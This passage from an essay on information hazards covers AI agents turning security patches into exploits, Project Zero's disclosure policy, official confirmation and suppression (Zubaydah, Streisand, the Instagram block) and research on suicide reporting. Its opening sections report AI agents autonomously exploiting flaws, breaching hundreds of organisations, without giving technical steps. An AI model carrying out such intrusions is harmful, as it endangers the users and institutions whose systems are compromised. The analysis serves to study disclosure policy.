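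Agents find many flaws without hints from a vendor. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the open-source file-copying program rclone, wrote on a technology forum that the project had received about 20 security reports through the code-hosting site GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. That is about 240 times the earlier rate. Willison (2026), who reproduces the comment, reports that Craig-Wood found something worth looking at in about three-quarters of the reports. The people who sent them were trying to help, but anyone else running similar tools could have found the same flaws and kept quiet.

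### Patches that become exploits

A patch gives an attacker much more information about a flaw than a rumour does. On November 16, 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers had, for the first time, used an AI framework to turn patches into exploits with no human involved. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, investigators came across the framework on a server that its operator had left exposed. The framework monitored popular web applications for patches, then drafted exploits and ran them automatically. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

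Data stolen from victims was on the same server, so the operator had evidently broken into something. But the server also held more ordinary attack tools, which the operator may have used for part of the break-in. Two months earlier, Google's researchers had written that they had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind against real targets. They now think attackers may find patched flaws a more efficient use of AI than zero-days, because with a patched flaw the model has only a limited amount of material to study.

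The timings are clearest in the case of PaperCut, which makes software that organisations use to manage their printers. In late August 2026, attackers were exploiting two flaws in the software before any public notice. Within a day of the notice, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after the notice, someone began a mass campaign that is believed to have used language models too.

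*Agents Gone Wild*, a report from the internet monitoring company GreyNoise, counts 440 compromised PaperCut installations in 48 countries. At one point the attackers got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They breached 395 organisations in total (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). Hundreds of AI agents took part, and nearly half of the servers belonged to educational organisations (Ticong, 2026, *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*).

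The most plausible explanation is that a few people knew about the flaws in August and the notice helped many more find out. The mass campaign came after the notice, when outsiders had shown that a day was enough to build an exploit. But those 395 break-ins can't be attributed simply to the notice, because some attackers knew about the flaws beforehand and might have launched a mass campaign anyway.

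Speed matters because users install patches gradually. If half of the remaining users install a patch every $H$ days, the share still exposed after $t$ days is

$$u(t) = 2^{-t/H}.$$

The table gives this share at the moment when an exploit is ready, for slow and fast users. The rates are invented.

| Exploit ready after | Exposed if half patch every 10 days | Exposed if half patch every day |
|---|---|---|
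| 30 days | 12.5% | almost none |
| 4 days | 76% | 6% |
| 1 day | 93% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 98% | 84% |

When users are slow to patch, an exploit that appears one day after a notice can reach more than seven times as many unprotected computers as one that appears 30 days after the same notice. Users who patch quickly are much safer, although even they can't do much about an exploit that appears within six hours.

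The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how little time maintainers can have to respond when word of a flaw spreads. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, had planned to release patches for two serious flaws on October 22. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' identifiers in a public catalogue began circulating on forums, with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. The maintainers moved their announcement up to that evening and the release to October 21.

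Half an hour after the announcement, Calif, one of the security firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Willison reports that exploits were circulating that night, before anyone could install a patch. The PHP Foundation attributes part of this speed to the video, which revealed a few details and proved that the attack worked. The case therefore gives the rumour argument only limited support. It began with a leak that contained almost nothing, but without the video, the identifiers might have led to much less.

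PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, compares open-source maintainers to the Allies after they broke the German Enigma code. The Allies sometimes left intelligence unused because acting on it would have revealed that they could read the messages. Similarly, a maintainer who publishes a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. PentesterLab still thinks defenders have the advantage, because AI also helps them write patches faster and attackers have to find targets that have not updated. The comparison is imperfect because a maintainer who leaves a flaw unpatched keeps users exposed to anyone who finds it independently.

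### Project Zero's early announcements

In July 2025 Project Zero went further and began announcing flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Willis (2025) explained on the team's behalf that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself. Google Big Sleep, a related project, adopted the same policy.

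The policy addresses a delay that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker may write a patch for its software and send it to the companies that build phones with its chips, but the phones' owners aren't safe until those companies pass the patch on and the owners install it. Project Zero had found that this gap greatly extended how long a flaw lasted. A phone company that knows its supplier has received a report can ask about the patch and prepare to test it. Outsiders can also measure how long each patch takes to reach users.

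The objection is that the notice points attackers to a product while experts know it has a flaw and users have no patch. Bruce Schneier, who favoured openness in his essay on secrecy, wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

Willis said the notice would not help attackers. Before the deadline, the team would release no technical details, demonstration code or anything else that it believed would materially help someone find the flaw. He expected more public attention to unfixed flaws and accepted that this would be a nuisance for vendors that supply no other companies, but said these vendors now accounted for a minority of the team's reports. He also argued that it is neither surprising nor alarming that software has flaws.

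Willis's remark about blueprints addresses the risk from data, in Bostrom's terms, but the objection is about attention. Willis's other point, that everyone expects software to have flaws, is the better reply, but it is stronger for some products than for others. The first entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the page that lists the notices, included two for Microsoft Windows and one for the Dolby Unified Decoder. Windows is enormous and everyone assumes that it contains undiscovered flaws, so an attacker learns practically nothing from another report about it. An audio decoder has much less code to search, and many attackers may never have thought of looking there.

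Madhavapeddy's experience does not refute the policy, because his agents had a rough idea of what the flaw was about, while Project Zero names only the product. But Willis wrote his reply a year before Madhavapeddy's experience, and it needs checking against what agents can do in 2026. A useful check would compare attacks on the announced products with attacks on similar products in the weeks after each notice. Willis promised to monitor the policy's effects and share the findings. Project Zero's FAQ, last revised on the day the policy began, still describes the policy as a trial.

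### Why defenders want notices, and what faster exploits change

The basic argument for notices is that users can't patch flaws they don't know about. A school's computer manager won't rush to install a patch, or take a vulnerable server offline, without some reason to think the problem is urgent. Project Zero adds that attackers have the resources to study a patch in depth and most defenders don't. If the vendor withholds the details, determined attackers will work them out anyway, but defenders will lack information they could use to test the patch, detect attacks or decide what to patch first.

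The argument for publishing the details of a flaw once a patch is available is stronger than it used to be. Withholding them protects users very little if an AI agent can recover them from the patch in hours, and users have less time to decide whether the patch matters. But a notice helps only those who can act on it quickly. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, reports that Google's researchers put the realistic time for patching internet-connected systems at about 24 hours. An organisation that approves changes once a week will miss that deadline however clear the notice is, and automatic updates would help it more than a better-written warning.

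The argument is much weaker before a patch exists. Users can still switch a program off or restrict access to it, which is worthwhile if attackers are already using the flaw, but most people can't stop using Windows for a month. The old open-source habit of discussing a patch in public for a week or two before releasing it is especially hard to defend, because attackers can read the patch while ordinary users may have nothing to install. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing security patches in private, releasing software continuously and blocking known attacks before they reach an unpatched program.

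Another reason to publish flaws is to press vendors to fix them. Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and found that many repairs took over six months and some never came. After Google's Project Zero team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another released security updates twice as often. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline before the team disclosed them. These figures don't prove that the deadlines were responsible, since vendors were under other pressures to improve, but the earlier record makes it hard to believe that private requests are enough.

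Faster exploits don't refute this argument, but they make it more dangerous to carry out the threat. The team had published the other 95 flaws without a patch, reasoning that turning one of its reports into a practical attack took substantial skill and money, and that anyone with those resources could find another flaw just as good. This is a version of the argument about determined attackers, and it depends on exploits being expensive to build. The PaperCut researchers needed a day to build one. Some of Project Zero's flaws are only one part of a longer attack and may still be hard to use, but the team can no longer assume that its reasoning holds for every flaw it publishes.

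A deadline also can't create more maintainers. PHP's security team took four weeks to acknowledge the report it received on August 24. This looks like the kind of delay that deadlines are meant to prevent, but vendors are also dealing with far more reports than before. Craig-Wood wrote that the flood of reports had taken a huge amount of his time, and that getting an official identifier for a flaw now took three or four weeks instead of two or three days. The database project PostgreSQL released its 2026 annual version two months later than usual, mainly because of security reports. If Mitra and Ransbotham were right that full disclosure does more damage in busy periods, this is a bad time to publish flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

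Finally, attackers may already know about a flaw before the public notice. Bilge and Dumitraş showed that this was sometimes true years ago, and there is more evidence of it now. Google says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it caught an attacker planning to make wide use of a zero-day exploit that was probably developed with AI. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* records an attempt to exploit a flaw in a Citrix product on September 24, 2026, before the flaw was disclosed. Faisal reports from Google's figures that attackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, including 22 in August. The 2025 average fits the total of 90 for that year in SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

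When some attackers already know about a flaw, there is good reason to fix it urgently and, if they are using it, to warn the people at risk. But the PaperCut campaign suggests that telling other attackers can still do harm. Easier searching also makes it more likely that somebody else will find a flaw during the 90 days when only the vendor and the finder are supposed to know about it. Vendors who can repair flaws faster therefore have good reason to accept shorter deadlines, but a public notice issued before a patch is ready still gives attackers a head start.

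## What people infer from confirmation, silence and suppression

The video that Calif published by mistake contained few technical details about the PHP flaw, but anyone who watched it knew that the attack worked. People learn from who is speaking and why, as well as from what is said, so an official can reveal something by confirming a widely reported story. People also draw conclusions when an official refuses to comment or tries to stop somebody else from speaking.

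### How much a confirmation adds

Suppose newspapers report a rumour that a government is holding secret talks with a rebel group, and a careful reader thinks it 60% likely to be true. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the new evidence would be if the rumour were true than if it were false:

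$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{false})}.$$

Suppose the foreign minister would confirm a true rumour of this kind half the time, but a false one only once in 200 times. The likelihood ratio is 100, so a confirmation raises the odds that the rumour is true to 150 to 1. Another newspaper that copies its rivals would be nearly as likely to print the rumour if it were false as if it were true, so its story adds little evidence. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

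| What the reader observes | Chance if the rumour is true | Chance if it is false | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another newspaper repeats it | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| The minister confirms it | 50% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| The minister does not confirm it | 50% | 99.5% | 43% |

The last row shows that silence is also evidence, because this minister sometimes confirms true rumours. If she also denied every false rumour and said "no comment" only about true ones, "no comment" would confirm the rumour. Intelligence agencies try to avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny anything. The policy works only if they follow it even when a false story embarrasses them.

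Confirmation that raises confidence from 60% to 99% matters most to somebody who is deciding whether to commit money or people and wouldn't do so on a rumour. Confirmation matters much less to somebody who is already 98% confident, because their confidence can rise by at most two percentage points. If confirming a well-known fact does serious harm, most of that harm must therefore come from something other than increased confidence.

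### A detention site that everyone had read about

Abu Zubaydah was the first suspected al-Qaeda member the CIA held at a "black site", one of its secret prisons abroad. From December 2002 to September 2003 the agency allegedly held him in Poland. The press had reported this for years, and in 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found it was true. When Polish prosecutors investigated, he asked an American court to order two former CIA contractors, who had helped devise the agency's interrogation programme, to testify about his treatment. The US government objected under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security.

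The Supreme Court ruled for the government in the case, *United States v. Zubaydah*, on March 3, 2022. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that information in the public domain may sometimes still be a state secret, as quoted in Medill on the Hill's *Supreme Court rules government can withhold information about alleged CIA black site* (2022). According to Lawfare, he thought that any testimony from the contractors would tend to confirm or deny that there had been a site in Poland. They had been insiders, so their word would carry much the same weight as the CIA's own, unlike a newspaper report or even a foreign court's finding.

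He meant harm to relations with foreign intelligence services. At the hearing, Brian Fletcher, the government's lawyer, had told the U.S. Supreme Court that covert partnerships depend on partners' trust that the United States will keep them confidential. If American testimony confirmed one partner's role, others might be less willing to help. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) explains that the majority also considered Zubaydah's need for the confirmation weak. Zubaydah mainly wanted evidence of how his captors had treated him, and the Polish prosecutors had little need of American testimony to locate the alleged site in their own country.

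Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, he accepted that the original disclosures might have damaged national security, but found nothing in the record to suggest that making the government acknowledge "what the world already knows to be true" would add to the damage. This is almost the purest form of the already-public argument, and Gorsuch rightly applied it to added harm. He observed that the government had already declassified Zubaydah's detention at a black site, and that the main question was what had happened to him there. He also suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location could stay secret but objected to dismissing the whole case.

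If the only danger were that people would learn about Poland, Gorsuch would clearly have the stronger argument, because anyone who had followed the story was already close to certain. The majority's case is stronger on what foreign services would learn about the United States, since they could know all about the Polish site and still be unsure whether Washington would keep its promises to them. An official admission can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. That makes an ally's sworn testimony harder for a Polish minister to ignore than a newspaper report.

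But Breyer's reasoning would allow a government to withhold confirmation of almost anything it had done with an ally, however notorious. The evidence of harm also comes mainly from the agency that wants the secrecy. A foreign intelligence service might see a difference between the CIA breaking its word and a court overruling the CIA, but outsiders can't easily check how much that difference matters to such services.

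The argument applies only to people whose word would settle the matter or who have promised to keep quiet. A CIA officer can therefore do harm by repeating the reports about Poland, while a blogger who repeats them does practically none, because the blogger neither confirms them nor betrays a partner.

### The papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Soviet nuclear research stopped the following year, when Germany invaded and most physicists moved to other war work. Flerov thought it should continue, but he could not persuade his colleagues or the government. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one.

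The Linda Hall Library calls this inference "almost Holmesian". American papers on fission had begun to dwindle in 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, even though fission was the most exciting subject in physics. This made it less likely that American physicists had simply left for other war work, as Soviet physicists had. An expert who knew which papers to expect could see that they were missing, but most people would not have noticed.

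The historian David Holloway's research suggests that secrecy did not give the bomb away. Reviewing his book for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote that it was not clear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible, and had heard about German work. In September 1941, seven months before Flerov wrote, a spy in London had first confirmed Britain's decision to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Flerov was already campaigning for a Soviet programme when he noticed the gap, which gave him a better argument for one.

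Stalin authorised new atomic research in September 1942, but it went slowly. He made the bomb a high-priority industrial project only after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work, could then have anything he asked for.

The bombing of Hiroshima gave the Soviet bomb project undeniable confirmation that an atomic bomb would work. Doubts about intelligence had made extra work for the project. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw it, feared that the British had planted the stolen reports to mislead him. Even after the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a description of the American bomb, Kurchatov's colleagues checked everything because they were unsure it was reliable. Peierls counts the knowledge that a bomb would work among the Soviet scientists'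 advantages, along with stolen and published information. Bostrom notes more generally that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it.

But Hiroshima also gave Stalin a motive to build a bomb. He feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the terms of the peace, and he would have feared this even if his scientists had never doubted that a bomb was possible. The jump in funding therefore doesn't show how much the confirmation alone mattered. Still, the order of events suggests that the silence of American journals had a much smaller effect than the spies' reports or the bomb itself.

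### When suppression attracts readers

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer whose archive of California coastline pictures included her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. In the following month, more than 400,000 people visited the site. The Streisand effect is named after this case.

When an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it, curiosity and news coverage explain most of the effect, and some people also copy the material out of defiance. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may also infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Similarly, a minister who says "no comment" only when a rumour is true reveals that it is true. Bostrom's example of the effect is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright,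 which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

A French case from 2013 shows how trying to suppress information can both draw attention to it and affect what people infer about it. France's domestic intelligence agency, then called the DCRI, wanted Wikipedia to delete its French article about Pierre-sur-Haute, a military radio station on a hilltop in central France, because the agency said it contained classified information. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked which passages were classified and declined to remove the article when the agency would not say. The article relied on public material, in particular a local television report that the air force had helped to make.

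In April the agency summoned Rémi Mathis, a librarian who had not helped write the article but had the technical power to delete it, and threatened him with arrest and prosecution. He deleted it and told other editors why. An editor in Switzerland soon restored it, volunteers translated it into other languages, and it became the most viewed page on French Wikipedia, with more than 120,000 views in a weekend.

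To get one sentence removed, the agency would have had to tell a foreign organisation which sentence was secret, and so confirm it. It avoided this by demanding that the whole article be removed, but that still told every hostile intelligence service that something in a short text was true and sensitive. A service that had never heard of the station now had a good reason to study the article closely.

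The publicity did not necessarily do any harm. Nearly all of those 120,000 readers were presumably curious about the controversy and meant no harm to the radio station. A foreign military interested in French communications may already have known about the station. The page views show that the agency failed to keep the article obscure, which matters only if its obscurity was protecting something.

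### What happened when China blocked Instagram

William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied how people responded when China suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland on September 29, 2014, a few days into mass protests in Hong Kong. The block gave them a better way to learn how people usually respond to censorship than famous anecdotes do. People on the mainland could then reach Instagram only with a virtual private network (VPN), which connects them through a computer abroad, so a post tagged with a mainland location showed that its author had got around the block.

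Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 such Instagram posts from September and October, along with more than two million tweets from mainland China, where Twitter had been blocked since 2009. They also used app download rankings and visit counts for censored Wikipedia pages. They used Hong Kong, which was outside the firewall, as a comparison.

The number of mainland Instagram users in Hobbs and Roberts's sample fell from an average of 6,368 a day to 3,376 after the block. They say explicitly that this was not a Streisand effect, since Instagram gained no new users and lost nearly half of its old ones. But the 53% who remained needed VPNs, and one VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th place in China's iPhone download rankings to sixth. Someone with a VPN can also visit everything else the government blocks, and many did. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day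 of the block. Visits to censored Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including visits to pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People got the tool to keep looking at their friends' photographs, but it also gave them access to political material. Most of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers and athletes. The protests are unlikely to explain the surge, because sign-ups did not rise much in the first days of the protests and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump in the same way.

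Some of the evidence is rough. Only a small share of people tag their location, and the Wikipedia counts include readers outside China. The estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the block rests on several guesses about how often Instagram users post. The long-term effect was modest. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many Twitter users who had joined in the week after the block discussed his death as would be expected. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was only about half as likely as an ordinary user to discuss it.

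The study also contains good evidence that censorship usually works. Before the block, Hong Kong had roughly 65 times as many people tweeting per internet user as the mainland did, although a VPN was not hard to get. A small inconvenience had kept nearly everyone on the mainland off Twitter. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when censorship is sudden, when people have no good substitute for what they lose, and when the state doesn't punish them for getting around it. China had slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely, perhaps to give users time to leave gradually.

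Blocking can also stop people from finding information by chance. Chinese readers of Wikipedia tended to come across political and historical pages while reading about something else, and could no longer do so once the site was blocked. For a dangerous fact this could be an advantage, since the people who would learn the most from it are often those who would never have thought to look for it.

### The attempts that nobody hears about

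Most of these stories are subject to selection bias. Hardly anybody learns of suppression that succeeds, so a list of famous attempts will consist almost entirely of failures. Thousands of people may have persuaded a website to take down an embarrassing photograph in 2003 without becoming known for it.

A simple calculation shows what the objection does and doesn't establish. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed and leave the material with practically no readers, and let $m$ be the factor by which a failed attempt multiplies the number of readers. If the items would otherwise have had equally large readerships, suppression changes the average readership by a factor of

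$$(1 - s) \times m.$$

If 95% of suppression attempts reduce readership to zero and each failure multiplies it by ten, average readership falls by half. If each failure multiplies it by 1,000, average readership rises fiftyfold. Backfires may be rare, but they could still account for most of the total readership.

No one knows the true values of $s$ and $m$, and they must vary enormously, but a would-be censor can look at what failed attempts at suppression have in common. Wikipedia had editors outside France who objected to censorship on principle, any of whom could restore the page, and its large audience was easy to alert. By contrast, a request to remove an unread file from the website of a company that would rather avoid trouble might well succeed without anyone noticing.

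Readership is also a poor measure of harm, for the same reason as at Pierre-sur-Haute. A failed attempt to suppress information causes only embarrassment if it draws a million curious readers and no attackers. It may do more harm if only one person notices it, but that person is hostile and works out what the censor was afraid of.

### Late suppression and early restraint

Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to make hazardous information secret at a late stage can be counterproductive. Besides alerting bad actors, a public row may bring more notoriety or citations to people who want them. By then, copies usually exist and the author has a reason to fight. The US government sued *The Progressive* over an article that was already written, and the dispute over research on the H5N1 bird-flu virus began after a scientist had described his results at a conference.

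Restraint works better before information is published, but it requires agreement among everyone who could publish it. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their fission research secret because he feared that Germany would use it. He could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which defeated the plan that April by publishing evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that German scientists then "sprang into action".

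The following year, American physicists did agree to hold back their papers, which created the gap that Flerov noticed. The gap revealed far less than the papers would have. Flerov could infer that the Americans were working on a bomb, but he learned nothing about their results. Withholding papers is therefore worthwhile when the aim is to hide a method, but not when the project's existence is itself the secret.

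People who choose silence can make it less conspicuous by being consistent. A scientist who never begins a dangerous line of work leaves no unexplained break in a series of papers, and a journal that always asks for certain details to be left out reveals little by asking again. A sudden exception reveals that something is being hidden. For the same reason, intelligence agencies refuse to comment on false stories as well as true ones.

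A serious disadvantage of quiet restraint is that outsiders can't object to something they have never heard of. Streisand's lawsuit and the French agency's threats at least let people judge whether the demands were reasonable. In November 2005 the *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons but, at the request of senior US officials, did not name the Eastern European countries involved. Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania within a week. If every other organisation had also withheld the names, the CIA's partners would have been safer from retaliation, but Polish prosecutors might never have had a case to investigate.

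## How wording and presentation change the effect

To measure how much wording matters, researchers would ideally give two groups of readers the same dangerous facts in different forms and see which group did more harm. They can rarely do this, so most of the evidence on evocation hazards comes from cases in which the wording, the facts and the amount of attention all changed together.

### Five features of a dangerous account

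Suppose a newspaper learns that thieves can open a popular make of bicycle lock. It could report this in two dry sentences and advise owners to buy another lock. A livelier version might have any of five features:

- A vivid description of a theft is easier to remember, so the lock comes to mind more readily when a reader is thinking of stealing something.
- A claim of ease ("a child could do it") makes a reader who has thought of the theft more likely to try it. Al-Zawahiri's remark that the enemy kept calling certain weapons simple to produce suggests the same effect.
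- A claim of power ("no bicycle in the city is safe") promises a bigger reward, so it encourages readers both to consider the theft and to attempt it.
- A step-by-step account makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and may also make the task look more manageable.
- A flattering portrait of a thief makes theft look like something that a person the reader admires would do. Bostrom would also call this a template hazard.

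Some of these features are hard to change without changing the facts conveyed. "It takes ten seconds" is information as well as a boast, and readers can learn things from ordered steps that they couldn't learn from a jumbled list. Vividness and glamour are closer to pure presentation.

In the market cases, the phrase "cure for cancer" may have helped to lift EntreMed's shares, but a negative tone in tweets did not seem to make bank runs worse.

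### Deaths after news reports of suicide

News coverage of suicide provides much better data, because officials record every death and its date. Nearly all readers already know that suicide is possible, so a report of a suicide tells them little new. Researchers call a rise in suicides following such coverage the Werther effect, after the hero of a 1774 Goethe novel that reportedly led young men to imitate him.

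Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found 31 studies that compared deaths before and after non-fictional media reports. They based their main results on the 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias.

| Type of coverage | Studies | Change in deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 14 | 13% more suicides | 8% to 18% more |
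| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | 11 | 30% more suicides by that method | 18% to 44% more |
| Any coverage of suicide, per extra article | 5 | 0.2% more suicides | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more |

The second row is strong evidence against the already-public argument. The researchers excluded studies of newly emerging methods, so people were already using these methods before the coverage. The reports more likely had their effect by making a known option more salient to people already at risk, since they probably taught few readers that the method existed.

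Total suicides also rose, so these deaths can't all be people who would otherwise have died by another method, though some might be. The rise in one method doesn't easily explain the whole increase either. If a method accounts for a third of all suicides, a 30% rise in deaths by that method would add only 10% to the total. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of studies.

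The 13% estimate may be too high. Studies that found little or no effect seem to be missing from the published literature, and three of the 14 studies concerned the same actor. Dropping two of those lowers the estimate to 10%. The studies also followed deaths for 60 days at most, so they can't show whether some of the people who died would otherwise have died a few months later. On the other hand, the average includes regional politicians most people had never heard of, and the estimates for very famous people were higher.

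Reviewers who simply count studies have reached conflicting conclusions. Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* and concluded that most research supports a causal link. An earlier analysis of 55 studies found an apparent effect in only 36% of them. Counting is a poor method here because a small study can easily miss a 13% rise.

The BMJ analysis provides less evidence about wording, because a celebrity's death is itself news and none of the studies scored articles on how well they followed responsible-reporting advice. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and 8% after those of other celebrities. This fits the idea that people imitate those they identify with, but the studies of entertainers tended to concern one very famous person, so the amount of coverage could explain the difference.

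The result for general coverage is not very reassuring either. If the effects of successive articles multiply, the interval runs from a 3% fall to an 8% rise in suicides after ten extra articles. These studies also combined every kind of story, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out.

### What Vienna's newspapers changed

In the mid-1980s, newspapers in Vienna printed dramatic reports of suicides in one public setting, and the number of these deaths rose. In 1987, Austrian suicide-prevention specialists issued guidelines asking journalists to change their coverage. Newspapers then printed short reports, seldom on the front page, or did not report the suicides at all. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck later reported that suicides and attempts in that setting fell by more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second, and stayed low.

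The timing is striking, but the numbers were small and the specialists had acted during an unusually bad period, when some decline was likely anyway. The coverage in Vienna also changed in several ways at once. A short report on an inside page is less vivid than a sensational front-page one, and fewer people read it, so the fall can't show how much of the benefit came from calmer wording and how much from less attention.

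A later study of all suicides in Austria from 1946 to 2005 estimated that there were 81 fewer a year after the guidelines (95% interval 13 to 149). Many other things changed in Austria over those nearly 60 years, so the comparison between regions is more persuasive. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that the effect was clearest where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Those regions may also have had better mental health services.

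Scotti Requena and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of such guidelines from 11 countries or regions. After the guidelines came out, articles were 1.33 times as likely to leave out the method (95% interval 1.15 to 1.53), but sensational language did not clearly decrease. Journalists apparently found it easier to omit a specific fact than to change their tone, although omissions may also be easier for researchers to count.

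Only three of the studies measured deaths. Their combined estimate was 3% fewer suicides, with an interval from 16% fewer to 11% more. The reviewers, some of whom had worked on the original studies, say guidelines are unlikely to cause harm. That is plausible, since it is hard to see how leaving out a method would endanger anyone, but three studies with such different results can't establish it. The case for guidelines depends mainly on evidence that some coverage does harm.

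### Stories of coping

In a 2010 study, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues analysed 497 Austrian newspaper reports about suicide from the first half of 2005 and looked at changes in the number of suicides around the time of publication. Repeated reports of the same death, and reports that spread myths about suicide, were associated with increases. Articles about people who had considered suicide but not acted on it were associated with decreases. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of killing himself.

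This is closer to a test of presentation than the celebrity studies, because every article was about suicide, but it is still only a correlation. A cluster of deaths can cause repeated coverage, and an editor may have more room for a hopeful story in a quiet week. The articles also contained different facts, since a story about someone who survived a crisis describes a different event from a story about a death. With many features to compare, some associations would have appeared by chance.

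Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. A 2022 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Public Health* combined trials in which people saw either a story of hope and recovery or other material. It found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among more vulnerable participants. Such trials could not realistically measure an effect on deaths. If 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, a month-long trial would need roughly 120 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% difference in suicides.

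The evidence on helpful stories is also thinner than the evidence on harmful ones. Sisask and Värnik (2012) noted this imbalance in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, a review of 56 articles, and it persists. Still, the trials give editors a reason to do more than make every report duller, because a vivid account of someone getting through a crisis may help the same readers whom a vivid account of a death would put at risk.

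### How scientists and reporters described the H5N1 experiment

H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that rarely spreads between people, but by early 2012 it had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. At a conference in Malta on September 12, 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets to predict how a virus might behave in people.

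Fouchier described his H5N1 work dramatically. *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, an eyewitness account in Scientific American, quotes him as saying that his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1" and that someone had persuaded him to do "something really, really stupid". He twice called the results "very bad news". The conference newspaper quoted him as saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu.

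The first magazine report on the Fouchier ferret experiment attracted little notice. A New Scientist article a week later had the word "easy" in its headline, and Avian Flu Diary's *Science Publishes The Fouchier Ferret Study* (2012) credits that article with really calling attention to the experiment. However, the articles differed in more than wording, because New Scientist added that the virus had killed ferrets that caught it through the air.

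The descriptions became more alarming that winter. In November Fouchier told *Science* that this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His institution wrote on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although the experiment had involved no humans. ABC News reported that all 40 exposed ferrets had died, and the New York Times called the strain a "doomsday virus".

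On February 29, 2012, Fouchier presented some of his data at a public meeting in Washington. Cohen (2012) reports in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died or become severely ill, and that the virus spread less readily than seasonal flu. Fouchier blamed the press for the misunderstanding, but did not respond when *Science* asked about the discrepancy with his reported remarks in Malta. The revised paper, which *Science* published in June, confirmed that the virus could spread through the air between ferrets but had not killed those that caught it that way.

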